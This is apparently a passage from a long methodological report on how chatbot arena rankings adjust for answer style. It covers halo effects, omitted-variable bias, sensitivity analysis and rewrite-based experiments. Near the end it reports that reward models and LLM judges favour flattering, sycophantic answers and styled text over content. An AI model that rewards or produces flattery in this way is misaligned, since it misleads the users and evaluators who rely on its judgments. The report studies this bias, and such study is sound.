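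Length had the largest weight, with an increase of one standard deviation adding 5.56 points to the rating. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one often contained more information. Similarity to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. A regression on only the model and position explained 19.5% of the variation between answers to the same prompt. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. So the five features nobody had asked about predicted ratings at least as well as the seven proxies for what people said they wanted.

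Participants said they wanted facts and rewarded length, but these preferences may not conflict, because participants may have taken a longer answer as a sign of facts. The proxy for "factual and informative" was the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words. It had almost no relationship with how factual people found an answer, and length was a better predictor.

A second measure supports this reading. Chen, Zheng and Zhu scored each model by how other participants had perceived it, for example as safe or creative. People who prioritized a quality more gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong in it. The same test found no clear relationship when it used the text proxies. A small weight on "accuracy" may therefore mean only that the analyst measured accuracy badly.

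Participants' requests in their written feedback predicted how much weight they gave to length, but their rankings of the survey's abstract qualities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in feedback on other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

### The halo effect

People often don't rate separate attributes independently. In the halo effect, a person's overall impression influences their ratings of everything else. In HUMAINE, a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five responses each participant gives, four about particular qualities and one about the overall winner.

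Karim found almost the same in the much smaller study of bids for AI models. One component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the participants' five ratings as possible, explained 63.2% of the variance. It would explain 20% if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. A correlation of 0.54 between every pair of ratings would give 63.2%. Clarity and prose quality contributed almost equally to the component, although clarity is supposed to be functional and prose quality aesthetic.

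Prolific ran into this problem when it designed HUMAINE. In a pilot study described by Petrova and colleagues, 514 people rated conversations on 30 scales, which the researchers expected to reflect five distinct qualities. The estimated correlation between two of the five, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings could not be used to distinguish the two. The researchers reduced the list to the four qualities that HUMAINE now uses.

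One way the halo effect undermines attribute weights is that a rating may result from the preference it is supposed to explain. Suppose a reader likes answer A for its warm tone, votes for it, and then also rates it as clearer and more trustworthy. A regression of votes on clarity will give clarity a large weight even if it influenced no one's vote, because the clarity rating partly reflects the vote.

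The second problem is lost precision. When two attributes nearly always rise and fall together, few cases show the effect of either one alone. The correlation of 0.743 between Karim's functional and aesthetic indices multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − 0.743²), or about 2.2. To estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated indices, the study would have needed more than twice as many participants. Collecting more votes solves this problem but not the first.

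A strong common factor doesn't prove a halo effect, because good answers may really be clearer and more original as well. Karim concludes that users see only one quality, "goodness", but ratings alone can't show whether the attributes overlap in the answers or in readers' judgments. An experimenter would have to change one attribute and see whether the ratings of the others changed too.

People also don't always extend their overall impression to every attribute. In 17% of HUMAINE's decisive votes, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one of the four qualities. In the earlier run, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. In the PRISM data, the link between people's priorities and their ratings weakened but remained after Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed each model's general reputation for quality.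 The ratings contain some information about separate attributes, but much less than the number of attributes suggests.

Taking the scores from a language model avoids the first problem if the model doesn't know the vote, but the model may still show a halo effect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested models on student essays and found that their scores for several criteria reflected a common impression when one request asked for all of them. Using a separate request for each criterion halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the models were more prone to this than trained human raters.

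The similarity between the 66% limit on accuracy and the 65% of variance explained by one overall judgement is probably a coincidence. Prolific suggests that halo also explains the limit, because if most of a rating is one overall judgement, that judgement's share of the variance is a natural ceiling on accuracy. It calls the match "probably not a coincidence". But a share of variance starts at zero, while the accuracy of a guess between two answers starts at 50%, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match. The 65% measures how closely a person's five responses agree with each other, which doesn't limit how well the conversation can predict them.

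### Differences between people

These weights are all averages, and people differ. Movva and colleagues fitted a regression to Community Alignment that gave each person a separate weight for each feature. People differed most on prose paragraphs versus bulleted lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between people, and about 18% of people preferred paragraphs. An adjustment based on the average lowers a model's score for using lists, to offset the advantage they give on average, even though lists counted against the model with these voters.

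People also differ in how they weigh length. In PRISM, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, both in standardized units. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. These differences were stable from one conversation to the next.

Working out which participants belong to that 9% is much harder. A typical participant had six conversations with about four answers each, which left about 22 ratings for estimating twelve weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that so little data would produce a correlation about this low even if the differences between people were real, so the result doesn't show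 that people lack stable tastes.

Personal information also improved prediction only slightly. A regression with the same weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of answer pairs. The most useful personal information, a participant's written feedback on other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the regression with a more flexible method, still with no personal information, added 1.11 points.

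Short voting histories make it easy to overstate how much people disagree. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking of models for each of 115 active arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and they conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences. With Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it a little after each vote, the average correlation was 0.43. Both figures come from the same votes, so the gap must come from the method. Some of these users had cast only 25 votes on a set of 20 models, which is two or three comparisons per model. With so few comparisons, Bradley-Terry gives extreme scores to any model that happened to win or lose them all, so even 115 people with identical tastes could have produced very different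 rankings.

Estimating fewer weights from more data works better. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues gave each person a separate weight only for paragraphs versus lists and kept the other weights the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per person, this raised the AUC on the person's other conversations by about 1.1%. With only a few conversations per person, choosing those whose answers differed most in format gave larger gains than choosing at random.

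## When the style coefficients are wrong

If a regression overestimates how much voters reward length, the adjusted ranking takes too many points from models that write long answers. The error usually comes from an attribute that affects votes but is missing from the data, so collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

### The effect of a missing attribute

Suppose that only length and completeness affect how much an answer appeals to voters, and that we could observe appeal directly. For any two answers, with all differences in standard deviations:

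difference in appeal = 0.2 × difference in length + 0.8 × difference in completeness

Longer answers also tend to be more complete:

difference in completeness = 0.5 × difference in length + a remainder unrelated to length

An analyst who measures length but not completeness in effect puts the second equation into the first:

difference in appeal = (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) × difference in length + 0.8 × remainder

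The regression therefore estimates a length coefficient of 0.6, three times the true value. In general:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + (effect of the omitted attribute × its slope on style)

The last term is the omitted-attribute bias, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) give the mnemonic "impact times its imbalance" in *Making sense of sensitivity*. The bias is zero if voters don't care about the missing attribute or if that attribute doesn't vary with style. If several attributes are missing, the bias is the sum of each one's impact times its imbalance.

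The error carries over to the ranking. For example, three models might each face an average rival in an arena with this length coefficient of 0.6. The thorough model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the rival's and more complete. The padded model's answers are as long as the thorough model's but no more complete than the rival's. The terse model's answers are one standard deviation shorter than the rival's but equally complete.

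| Model | Lead from length | Lead from completeness | Raw lead | Adjusted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Padded | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Terse | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A correct adjustment would leave each model with its lead from completeness. Instead, the regression over-adjusts. The thorough model loses 0.4 of real quality, or about 69 rating points, and looks no better than its rival. The padded model also loses 69 points too many, and the terse model gains 69 too many. The error is the same size for all three because the regression subtracts 0.6 for each standard deviation of length, whatever the added text contains.

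The estimated effect of length can also be too low, in which case the adjustment removes too little. This happens if long answers repeat themselves and voters dislike repetition. Refusals push the estimate up instead. They are short and plain, and Movva and colleagues found that they lose many votes. A regression without a column for refusals attributes some of those losses to the lack of length and formatting.

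### What changes with yes-or-no votes

In a logistic regression the formula is only approximate, because win rates don't average the way log-odds do. Suppose completeness is unrelated to length, so the linear formula gives no bias. An answer is one standard deviation more complete than its rival on half the prompts and one standard deviation less complete on the rest. At equal length, it wins 69% of the votes on the first half and 31% on the second, or 50% overall. If it is also one standard deviation longer, it wins 73.1% and 35.4%, or 54.3% overall, which is 0.17 in log-odds, although the true effect of length is 0.2.

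Leaving out anything that affects votes shrinks the other coefficients, including the model coefficients, towards zero in this way. In the first example, the length coefficient would be about 0.56 instead of 0.6. Adding a control can therefore raise a style coefficient slightly even if the control is unrelated to style. This effect can't make a style coefficient fall, so a large fall after adding controls means that the style feature varied with the added controls.

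### Three drops in the coefficient on bold text

Zilinskas and colleagues use French votes to show how much a style coefficient depends on the other variables in the regression. They took the July 2026 data from compar:IA, the French government's arena, and kept the French conversations in which the voter picked a winner. After dropping three models with fewer than 100 votes each, they had 137,113 votes on 116 models. Their main regression has a column for each model and five formatting features. The table shows how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation, first with that feature alone and then with all five together.

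| Feature | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Bold falls from 27.0% to 19.0% when the regression includes all five features, because answers with more bold text also tend to have more headings and lists. When bold is the only feature, its estimate includes their effects too. With all five, the regression compares answers with the same number of headings and lists but different amounts of bold text. Such pairs are less common, and the result depends on how the regression divides the effect among features that usually appear together.

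The estimate for bold text fell again when Zilinskas and colleagues added length and seven measures of language, covering readability, vocabulary and sentence length. Some answers lacked one of these measures, which left 127,092 votes. On those votes, the estimate falls from 20.4% with formatting alone to 11.0% with everything included. Comparing 11.0% with the earlier 19.0% would mix the effect of the new controls with the effect of losing 10,000 votes. In log-odds, the coefficient falls by 44%, so nearly half of the apparent reward for bold text was associated with longer answers or different language.

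The third drop, from 29.1% without the model columns to 11.0% with them, reflects differences between models. Adding the model columns lowers the estimate for average sentence length from 23.7% to 2.3%, so most of voters' apparent preference for long sentences is a preference for the models that write them.

Adding controls doesn't always make a coefficient more accurate. The language measures include the ordinary type-token ratio, which falls as a text gets longer. Holding it constant means comparing a short answer with a long one that has an unusually varied vocabulary for its length. The length coefficient of 8.3% comes from that comparison, so it is a poor estimate of how much voters reward length in general.

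These choices have large effects on the ranking. Adjusting for the five formatting features moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. With all thirteen features, one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b, fell 48 places. The drops in the bold coefficient show that the measured features overlap, but not how much of the remaining 11.0% belongs to correctness or completeness, which nobody measured. (Benchmarks from outside the arena did not settle which ranking is better.)

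### Why model columns don't solve the problem

A model coefficient is a single number, so it accounts for a model's average quality but not for how quality varies among its answers. That variation may correlate with style.

A regression can give bold text a positive coefficient even when no voter cares about it. For example, a model might misinterpret half its prompts. When it interprets a prompt correctly, it writes a full answer with six bold terms and wins 70% of the time. When it doesn't, it writes a short, vague answer with no bold terms and wins 30% of the time. Its opponents always use three bold terms. The model wins half its votes overall, so its own coefficient equals its opponents'. The difference in bold terms is +3 for its good answers and −3 for its bad ones. A 70% win rate is 0.847 in log-odds and a 30% win rate is −0.847, so the regression fits both exactly with a coefficient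 of 0.847/3, or about 0.28, for each bold term.

Now suppose the arena adds a model that uses six bold terms in every answer, good or bad. The adjustment subtracts 0.85, or 147 points, from its lead over these opponents, even though the bolding never won it any votes.

Random pairing doesn't prevent this either. It stops users from choosing the models, but a model's good answers can still have more formatting than its bad ones. When Zilinskas and colleagues used only the votes on random pairs, the coefficient on bold in the full regression was 12.4%, close to the 11.0% for all votes. They say their controls miss several things, including correctness, refusals, prompt difficulty and conversation history.

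### A correlation of −0.98

Zilinskas and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.98 between how much formatting each model uses and how much its rating changed after adjustment. This follows almost automatically from the method, so it isn't strong evidence that the adjustment found and removed a bias. The adjustment subtracts roughly the style coefficients times the amount by which a model's formatting exceeds its opponents', so models with more formatting have to lose more.

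The correlation would be just as strong even if the coefficients were badly wrong. In the example with completeness, each model's rating changes by −0.6 times its extra length, so the correlation is −1 even though two-thirds of the subtraction is a mistake. A weak or positive correlation would have suggested a programming error, and Zilinskas and colleagues treat the correlation only as confirmation that the adjustment works as designed.

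Two of their other checks also fit both explanations. Models that format more have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but the ratings come from the same votes, so voters may be rewarding formatting or the better models may use more of it. Bold text is associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning among the lowest-rated models and 13.5% among the highest-rated. Formatting may help weak models more, or weak models may vary more in quality and use bold mainly in their more useful answers.

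### Slow answers and careful thinking

Loading time, for example, may be a proxy for quality. Scale AI guessed that users favoured slower answers because the wait suggested careful thinking. A simpler explanation is that slow models often think for longer, which improves some of their answers. Scale AI acknowledges that unobserved confounders could explain the association.

Scale AI tested three Claude models with and without extended thinking. The table shows their ranks before and after adjusting for loading time alone.

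| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted for loading time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 7 | 8 |

The adjustment moved every thinking version lower, and for both Opus models it separated two versions that had shared a rank. In the final ranking, which also adjusts for length and markdown, the thinking versions score 26 to 42 points below their faster counterparts.

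In direct comparisons, however, the thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, with little difference on easier ones. If users liked waiting, thinking should have helped on easy prompts too, unless the thinking versions answered those almost as quickly as the non-thinking versions. The results better fit the explanation that thinking improves answers to hard questions. A model column can't account for this benefit, because a model probably thinks longest on the prompts where thinking helps most. The loading-time coefficient therefore includes some of the improvement, and adjusting for loading time removes that part.

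A delay caused by a busy server would be more informative because it is unrelated to the quality of the answer. Better still, a site could add random delays to finished answers. Until someone has done this, a ranking that controls for loading time probably penalizes models for thinking. Without the control, slow models may keep a few votes they won by seeming thoughtful, but that is a smaller risk.

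### One coefficient for different tasks

A style coefficient can also be right on average but wrong for most of the votes it adjusts. The table shows some of Zilinskas and colleagues' estimates by task, again as the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation.

| Task | Bold text | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | +19.0% | +0.8% |
| Coding | +28.1% | +13.1% |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2% |
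| Writing | +15.1% | −6.1% |
| Summaries | +34.7% | −4.5% |
| Advice | +38.9% | −1.5% |

The overall coefficient for code blocks is close to zero because gains in some tasks cancel losses in others. If a coding ranking used this coefficient, its scores would keep almost all of the advantage that code blocks give. That may be right, since code blocks make programs easier to copy, and answers with them are more likely to include working code than answers that only describe what to do. In a writing task, putting prose in a code block serves no purpose.

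For bold text, the average would penalize some models for a bonus they never received. A translation with one standard deviation more bold text would lose 0.174 in log-odds, or 30 points, although bold seems to cost votes in translation, if anything. (All the estimates by task are exploratory, and the one for translation comes from only 2,451 votes and has an interval that includes zero.)

The coefficients also vary with the length of the conversation. When the regression includes length and language, the bold coefficient still falls from 15.8% after a single question to 3.1% in longer conversations. The overall coefficient of 11.0% mostly reflects single-question conversations, which received 89% of the votes. An arena that used it to adjust a ranking for longer conversations would subtract 18 points per standard deviation of bold text, but the estimate for those conversations supports subtracting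 only about 5. The coefficients for length and vocabulary variety changed much less.

An analyst can allow for such differences by adding an interaction, a column that multiplies the style difference by an indicator for the type of vote. In the formatting-only regression, the bold coefficient is 0.263 for single questions, and the interaction for longer conversations is −0.191. The bold coefficient for longer conversations is therefore 0.072, or about 7% higher odds. The separate coefficients are less precise because each relies on fewer votes, and omitted attributes can still bias them.

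### How strong would the missing attribute have to be?

An analyst who can't measure completeness can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strongly it would have to affect both style and votes to explain away a style coefficient. The analysis doesn't show whether an attribute with effects that strong exists, but it gives people a specific number to debate instead of a vague worry about confounding.

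In the compar:IA data, adding length and language to the model lowered the bold coefficient from 0.186 to 0.104 in log-odds, a fall of 0.081. Unmeasured quality would have to lower it by another 0.104 to bring it to zero, about 1.3 times as much as length and language did.

Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, explains why this comparison is not enough. A coefficient may hardly move because there is little bias, or because the added controls have little to do with the outcome. Oster's example is a study of wages and education in which two kinds of ability affect wages, but the researcher can measure only the less important one. Controlling for it barely changes the coefficient on education, even if education has no effect. Similarly, when LMSYS added markdown to its regression, the length coefficient fell only from 0.267 to 0.249, but we can infer little from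 this about what adding completeness would do.

Oster therefore scales the movement in the coefficient by the movement in R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains. In simplified form, the corrected coefficient is:

b* ≈ b₁ − δ × (b₀ − b₁) × (R_max − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

Here b₀ and R₀ are the coefficient and R² without the controls, and b₁ and R₁ are the values with them. R_max is the R² the regression would have if it also included all the missing attributes. δ measures how closely the missing attributes are related to style, relative to the measured ones, and a value of 1 means both are equally related to it.

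The method works only for linear regression, so an analyst would have to apply it to a linear probability model, which predicts the win rate directly. In an invented example, one standard deviation of length raises the win rate by 10 percentage points without controls and by 7 with them, while R² rises from 0.05 to 0.08. Oster suggests setting δ to 1 and R_max to 1.3 times the R² with controls, here 0.104. The correction is then 3 × 0.024/0.03, or 2.4 points, which leaves an effect of 4.6 points. The effect would disappear if δ were 2.9, or if R_max were 0.15.

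Oster chose the factor of 1.3 so that at least 90% of results from a sample of randomized studies in economics journals would pass the test. Only about 45% of the non-randomized results in a similar sample passed. There is no reason to think the same value suits arena votes. Showing people the same comparison twice would give an upper limit on R_max. If left and right answers win equally often and people don't remember their first vote, the limit is twice the share of votes they repeat, minus one. The limit would be 0.60, far above 0.104, if people repeated 80% of their votes, and 0.10 if they repeated 55%. It includes the effect of personal tastes, some of which may have nothing to do with style.

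Cinelli and Hazlett criticize δ because it mixes the missing attribute's relationship to style with its effect on the outcome. δ can equal 1 even when the missing attribute explains much less of the variation in style than the measured ones. A large δ isn't fully reassuring either, because a much smaller value can be enough to reverse the sign of the coefficient. The formula also assumes that the missing attributes are unrelated to the controls, but completeness is probably related to headings and lists as well as to length. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) develops measures that allow for such relationships. In one application, the missing variables had to be only 3% as strong as the measured ones to reverse a result by the most cautious measure, but 54% as strong by a less cautious one.

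### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett propose a different summary, the robustness value. It uses the partial R², the share of the remaining variation that an attribute explains once the other columns are in the regression. If a missing attribute explains less than the robustness value of both the style feature and the outcome, it can't reduce the coefficient to zero. The calculation needs only the t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations:

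f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Their example uses a survey of people from Darfur to test whether being injured in an attack changed attitudes towards peace. The coefficient on injury has a t-value of 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of 13.9%. They compare this with gender, one of the strongest influences on who suffered violence within a village. A missing attribute as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of the remaining variation in injuries, too little to remove the effect.

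A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the logistic regression as linear, gives much lower values for the French votes.

| Feature | Change in odds | Approximate t-value | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +8.3% | 6.9 | 1.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 17.8 | 4.9% |

The t-values are larger than in the Darfur study, but only because there are so many votes. A missing attribute could reduce the coefficient on bold to zero if its correlation with both bold text and votes were only about 0.16, after accounting for the other columns. A correlation of that size with votes corresponds to roughly 40% higher odds of winning per standard deviation of the attribute. Prolific's substance score, a fairly crude measure, was associated with 28% higher odds within models. Correctness, completeness and relevance together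 could plausibly be associated with an increase of more than 40%, so the data don't rule out that voters are indifferent to bold text.

Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for a safe robustness value, because the right threshold depends on background knowledge about which missing attributes are plausible. They also warn against comparing the missing attribute with a weak control. It would be easy to show that an attribute as weak as emoji can't explain the length coefficient, but completeness probably has a stronger effect and might still explain it. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of such background knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an open problem.

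### Use on arena votes

No published study appears to have applied either method to arena votes. Zilinskas and colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" to mean publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is different from both methods. *Search Arena* (2025) fits the usual style regression to more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, but describes its results as purely correlational and leaves causal questions to later work.

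Researchers have used these methods on similar data. *The Language of Approval* (2025) relates features of Reddit posts to the approval they receive, and adds simulated confounders until each effect is no longer statistically significant. For most of the main effects, this took a confounder with a partial R² above 0.13, compared with 0.12 for the strongest measured confounder. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) calculated Oster's δ in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, a study of which comments Reddit's AI search tool selects. They used a linear probability model alongside a logistic regression and interpreted δ only where the coefficient had the same sign in both.

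Yes-or-no outcomes are therefore not a serious obstacle. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) likewise uses linear regression to model whether hospital patients survived for 30 days, and reports a robustness value of 4.2%. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite newer results that extend the approach to nonlinear models.

It is unclear how many independent observations Arena votes provide. Much of the variation in style is between models, so a regression without model columns relies heavily on comparisons among 116 models, even with 137,113 votes. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the robustness value to data in which the feature of interest varies by group.

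### Reporting sensitivity for a ranking

People who consult a ranking care more about the order of the models than about the coefficient on bold text. For any two models, an analyst can calculate how much of the style correction would have to be real style for the order to change. If s is that share:

A's lead = raw lead − s × (raw lead − adjusted lead)

Suppose A leads B by 40 points in the raw ranking and trails by 20 in the adjusted one. The full correction is then 60 points.

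| Share of the correction that is style | A's lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| One third | 20 |
| Two thirds | 0 |
| All | −20 |

B should rank above A only if style accounts for more than two-thirds of the correction. In the example with completeness, style accounted for one-third of the length coefficient (0.2 out of 0.6), which would leave A ahead by 20 points. The raw ranking corresponds to a style share of 0 and the adjusted ranking to a share of 1, but the true share can fall outside that range. It is above 1 if a missing attribute, such as repetition, makes length look less valuable than it is.

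In the first round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's model led the best agent's model by 21 points before style adjustment and trailed it by 1 point afterwards. The break-even share is 21/22, or about 95%, so NVIDIA's model would still lead if even a tenth of the correction reflected real quality. The round had only 795 votes, though, so chance alone could have produced either gap.

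## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

An experiment can avoid the problem of missing attributes. Suppose a model answers a question about mortgages with headings and bold terms, and the site randomly shows the user either the formatted answer or a plain-text version. The words are the same, so the formatted version can't be more accurate or more complete. Because the choice is random, it also doesn't depend on the difficulty of the prompt, the user's tastes or the model. If formatted answers win more often than plain ones, by more than chance would explain, the formatting caused the difference.

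LMSYS named randomized trials as a next step in 2024. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one.

### Designing a trial for an arena

Formatting is the easiest feature to randomize, because a site can just remove the markdown symbols. In each comparison, the site could remove the formatting from one answer, chosen at random, and count how often the formatted answer wins. Each model's answers would have formatting about half the time, so differences in strength between models would cancel out on average.

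An arena could show voters the same answer twice, once formatted and once plain, so that they have only the layout to judge. A small preference for headings could then decide nearly every vote, even if it would rarely outweigh a difference in content. The arena's operators need to know how much formatting matters when the answers also differ in other ways, and this test wouldn't measure that.

Removing the symbols can make a table unreadable, and it turns a bulleted list into a string of fragments, whereas a writer working in prose would have linked the points. The trial would therefore measure what markup adds to text written with markup in mind.

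The effect may be small, so the trial needs a lot of votes. With all their controls, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. If formatting had an effect of that size, the formatted answer would win 52.6% of comparisons between evenly matched models. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level:

votes needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.526 − 0.5)² ≈ 2,900

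The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when both answers are equally likely to win. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many votes. Even so, the French arena collected 2,900 decisive votes in French about every two weeks between its launch in October 2024 and July 2026.

A trial could also test whether formatting matters less in longer conversations. The French estimates for bold text, with all controls included, imply a difference that would take about 23,000 votes to detect, because so few votes follow longer conversations. Zilinskas and colleagues also suggest recording, with people's consent, how they scroll and how long they spend on an answer, to see whether formatting guides their attention.

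If an experiment showed that formatting affects votes half as much as the vote data suggest, an arena could halve its formatting coefficients, hold them fixed and refit the model scores. It would still need to test what voters understood to find out whether the formatting helped them.

### Rewriting an answer without changing its meaning

To change an answer's length or tone, someone has to pad, trim or reword it. Experimenters usually use a language model for this, and it may change more than they asked for.

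In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited popular Reddit comments about self-discipline. They told a language model to find gaps in each comment and fix them with small edits that kept its voice and message. The comments grew from an average of 113 words to 317. A second set of edits had a length limit and followed suggestions from people with experience giving advice. These versions averaged 120 words. Forty-nine raters compared both versions with two edited versions of GPT-4o's advice. They tended to rank the long version of the Reddit comment best overall and the short one worst. The raters may have liked the length, the polish or the extra advice, but the rankings can't show which.

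A language model asked to change only the style of a text can also change its content. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, had a model rewrite research ideas in several styles, and two annotators checked 40 pairs for each style. Simple paraphrases kept the scientific substance in 39 of the 40 pairs. A promotional style that stressed vision, novelty and usefulness kept it in 35, and the annotators thought the quality of the idea was unchanged in only 33. The rewrites that change style the most are the most useful for an experiment, but they may therefore be the least faithful to the original content.

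A style edit can change the content in ways that are easy to miss. Changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk", for example, barely shortens the text but makes the claim stronger. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 participants read scientific findings next to a language model's rewrites and marked which version sounded more confident. The same check would suit a style experiment.

### Rewriting twice

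*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for measuring how much a reward model's score depends on a single attribute of a text. The method cancels out changes that a rewriter makes every time. To test it, the researchers chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They put typos in some words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. The table traces one of these reviews.

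| Version | Opening | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see" | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see" | No | −5.6 |

First, GPT-4o rewrites the review to begin with a consonant, with instructions to change nothing else, but it also corrects the typos. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, although the typos caused the difference. GPT-4o then rewrites the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. Neither rewrite has typos, and they get the same score, so comparing them correctly shows that the first letter has no effect.

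If a is the effect of the attribute and c is the effect of the rewriter's corrections, the two comparisons are:

original − first rewrite = a − c

second rewrite − first rewrite = (a + c) − c = a

For reviews that begin with a consonant, the procedure runs in the other direction. RATE averages the differences over all the texts. It can also report the two directions separately, because removing an attribute from texts that have it may not have the same effect as adding it to texts that don't. Trimming a 600-word answer could help it, while padding a 50-word answer could hurt it.

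The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Length could easily violate the first assumption. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so the long rewrite would still contain more information than the short one.

An error that appears in both rewrites cancels out when they are compared, but it can still make both of them wrong. In another review, GPT-4o turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" and then into "My ex-girlfriend", so both rewrites misstate the relationship. If the rewriter changed a drug dose in the same way, readers would be comparing two wrong answers.

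The second rewrite matters most when the rewriter corrects something that affects the score and is more common in one group of texts. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimate from a single rewrite fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero. The second rewrite made little difference when they tested a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, whose output length shouldn't affect. Both methods estimated an effect of length close to zero, although the estimate from a single rewrite drifted downwards as they made long reviews more likely to be positive.

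Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Simply comparing the scores of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, and they suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from such comparisons. Because they tested programs, their results can't show how people vote. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60, so most of the cost of a similar study with people would be paying the participants.

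### Judges that should notice the content

The rewritten ideas that Ji and colleagues checked belong to SciStyleBench, a test for LLM judges. It contains 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the style, for instance by adding words, adding a grand vision or stating claims more confidently. Others change the content by removing the support for an idea, introducing a flaw or adding useful information.

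The measure of style bias is the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled version and for a simple paraphrase. Like RATE, it compares two rewrites, so corrections made in both should largely cancel. For four general-purpose models, the difference averaged 0.566 points. It was 1.185 points for clarity and 0.702 for feasibility. Wordy text may really be less clear, but describing an idea more confidently doesn't make it easier to carry out. The averages probably overstate the effect of style, because random variation in a judge's scores also produces absolute differences.

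Restyling also replaced 4.6% of the ideas in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top thirty, so a funder choosing thirty of the 600 ideas would make about five different choices because of how the ideas were written.

The versions with altered content were essential. The same four judges gave the version with better content a higher score only 50.4% of the time, with ties counted as failures. When one model trained to review papers also had background literature, its scores differed by only 0.078 points between styles. But it gave nearly all the versions the same score, so it also failed every test of content. In an experiment that varied only style, it would have appeared to be the least biased judge.

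Human evaluators need the same kind of test. In the earlier study, crowd workers, experts and language models compared answers with deliberate flaws, and the evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models better at judging accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. An arena trial could include some answers with known errors to measure how often people vote for a wrong answer because of its formatting.

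### People and models judging the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers made with the RATE procedure to study length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote the answers and the rewrites. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

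The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. The gap was wider for sycophancy, where the LLM judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time and people chose it about 50% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

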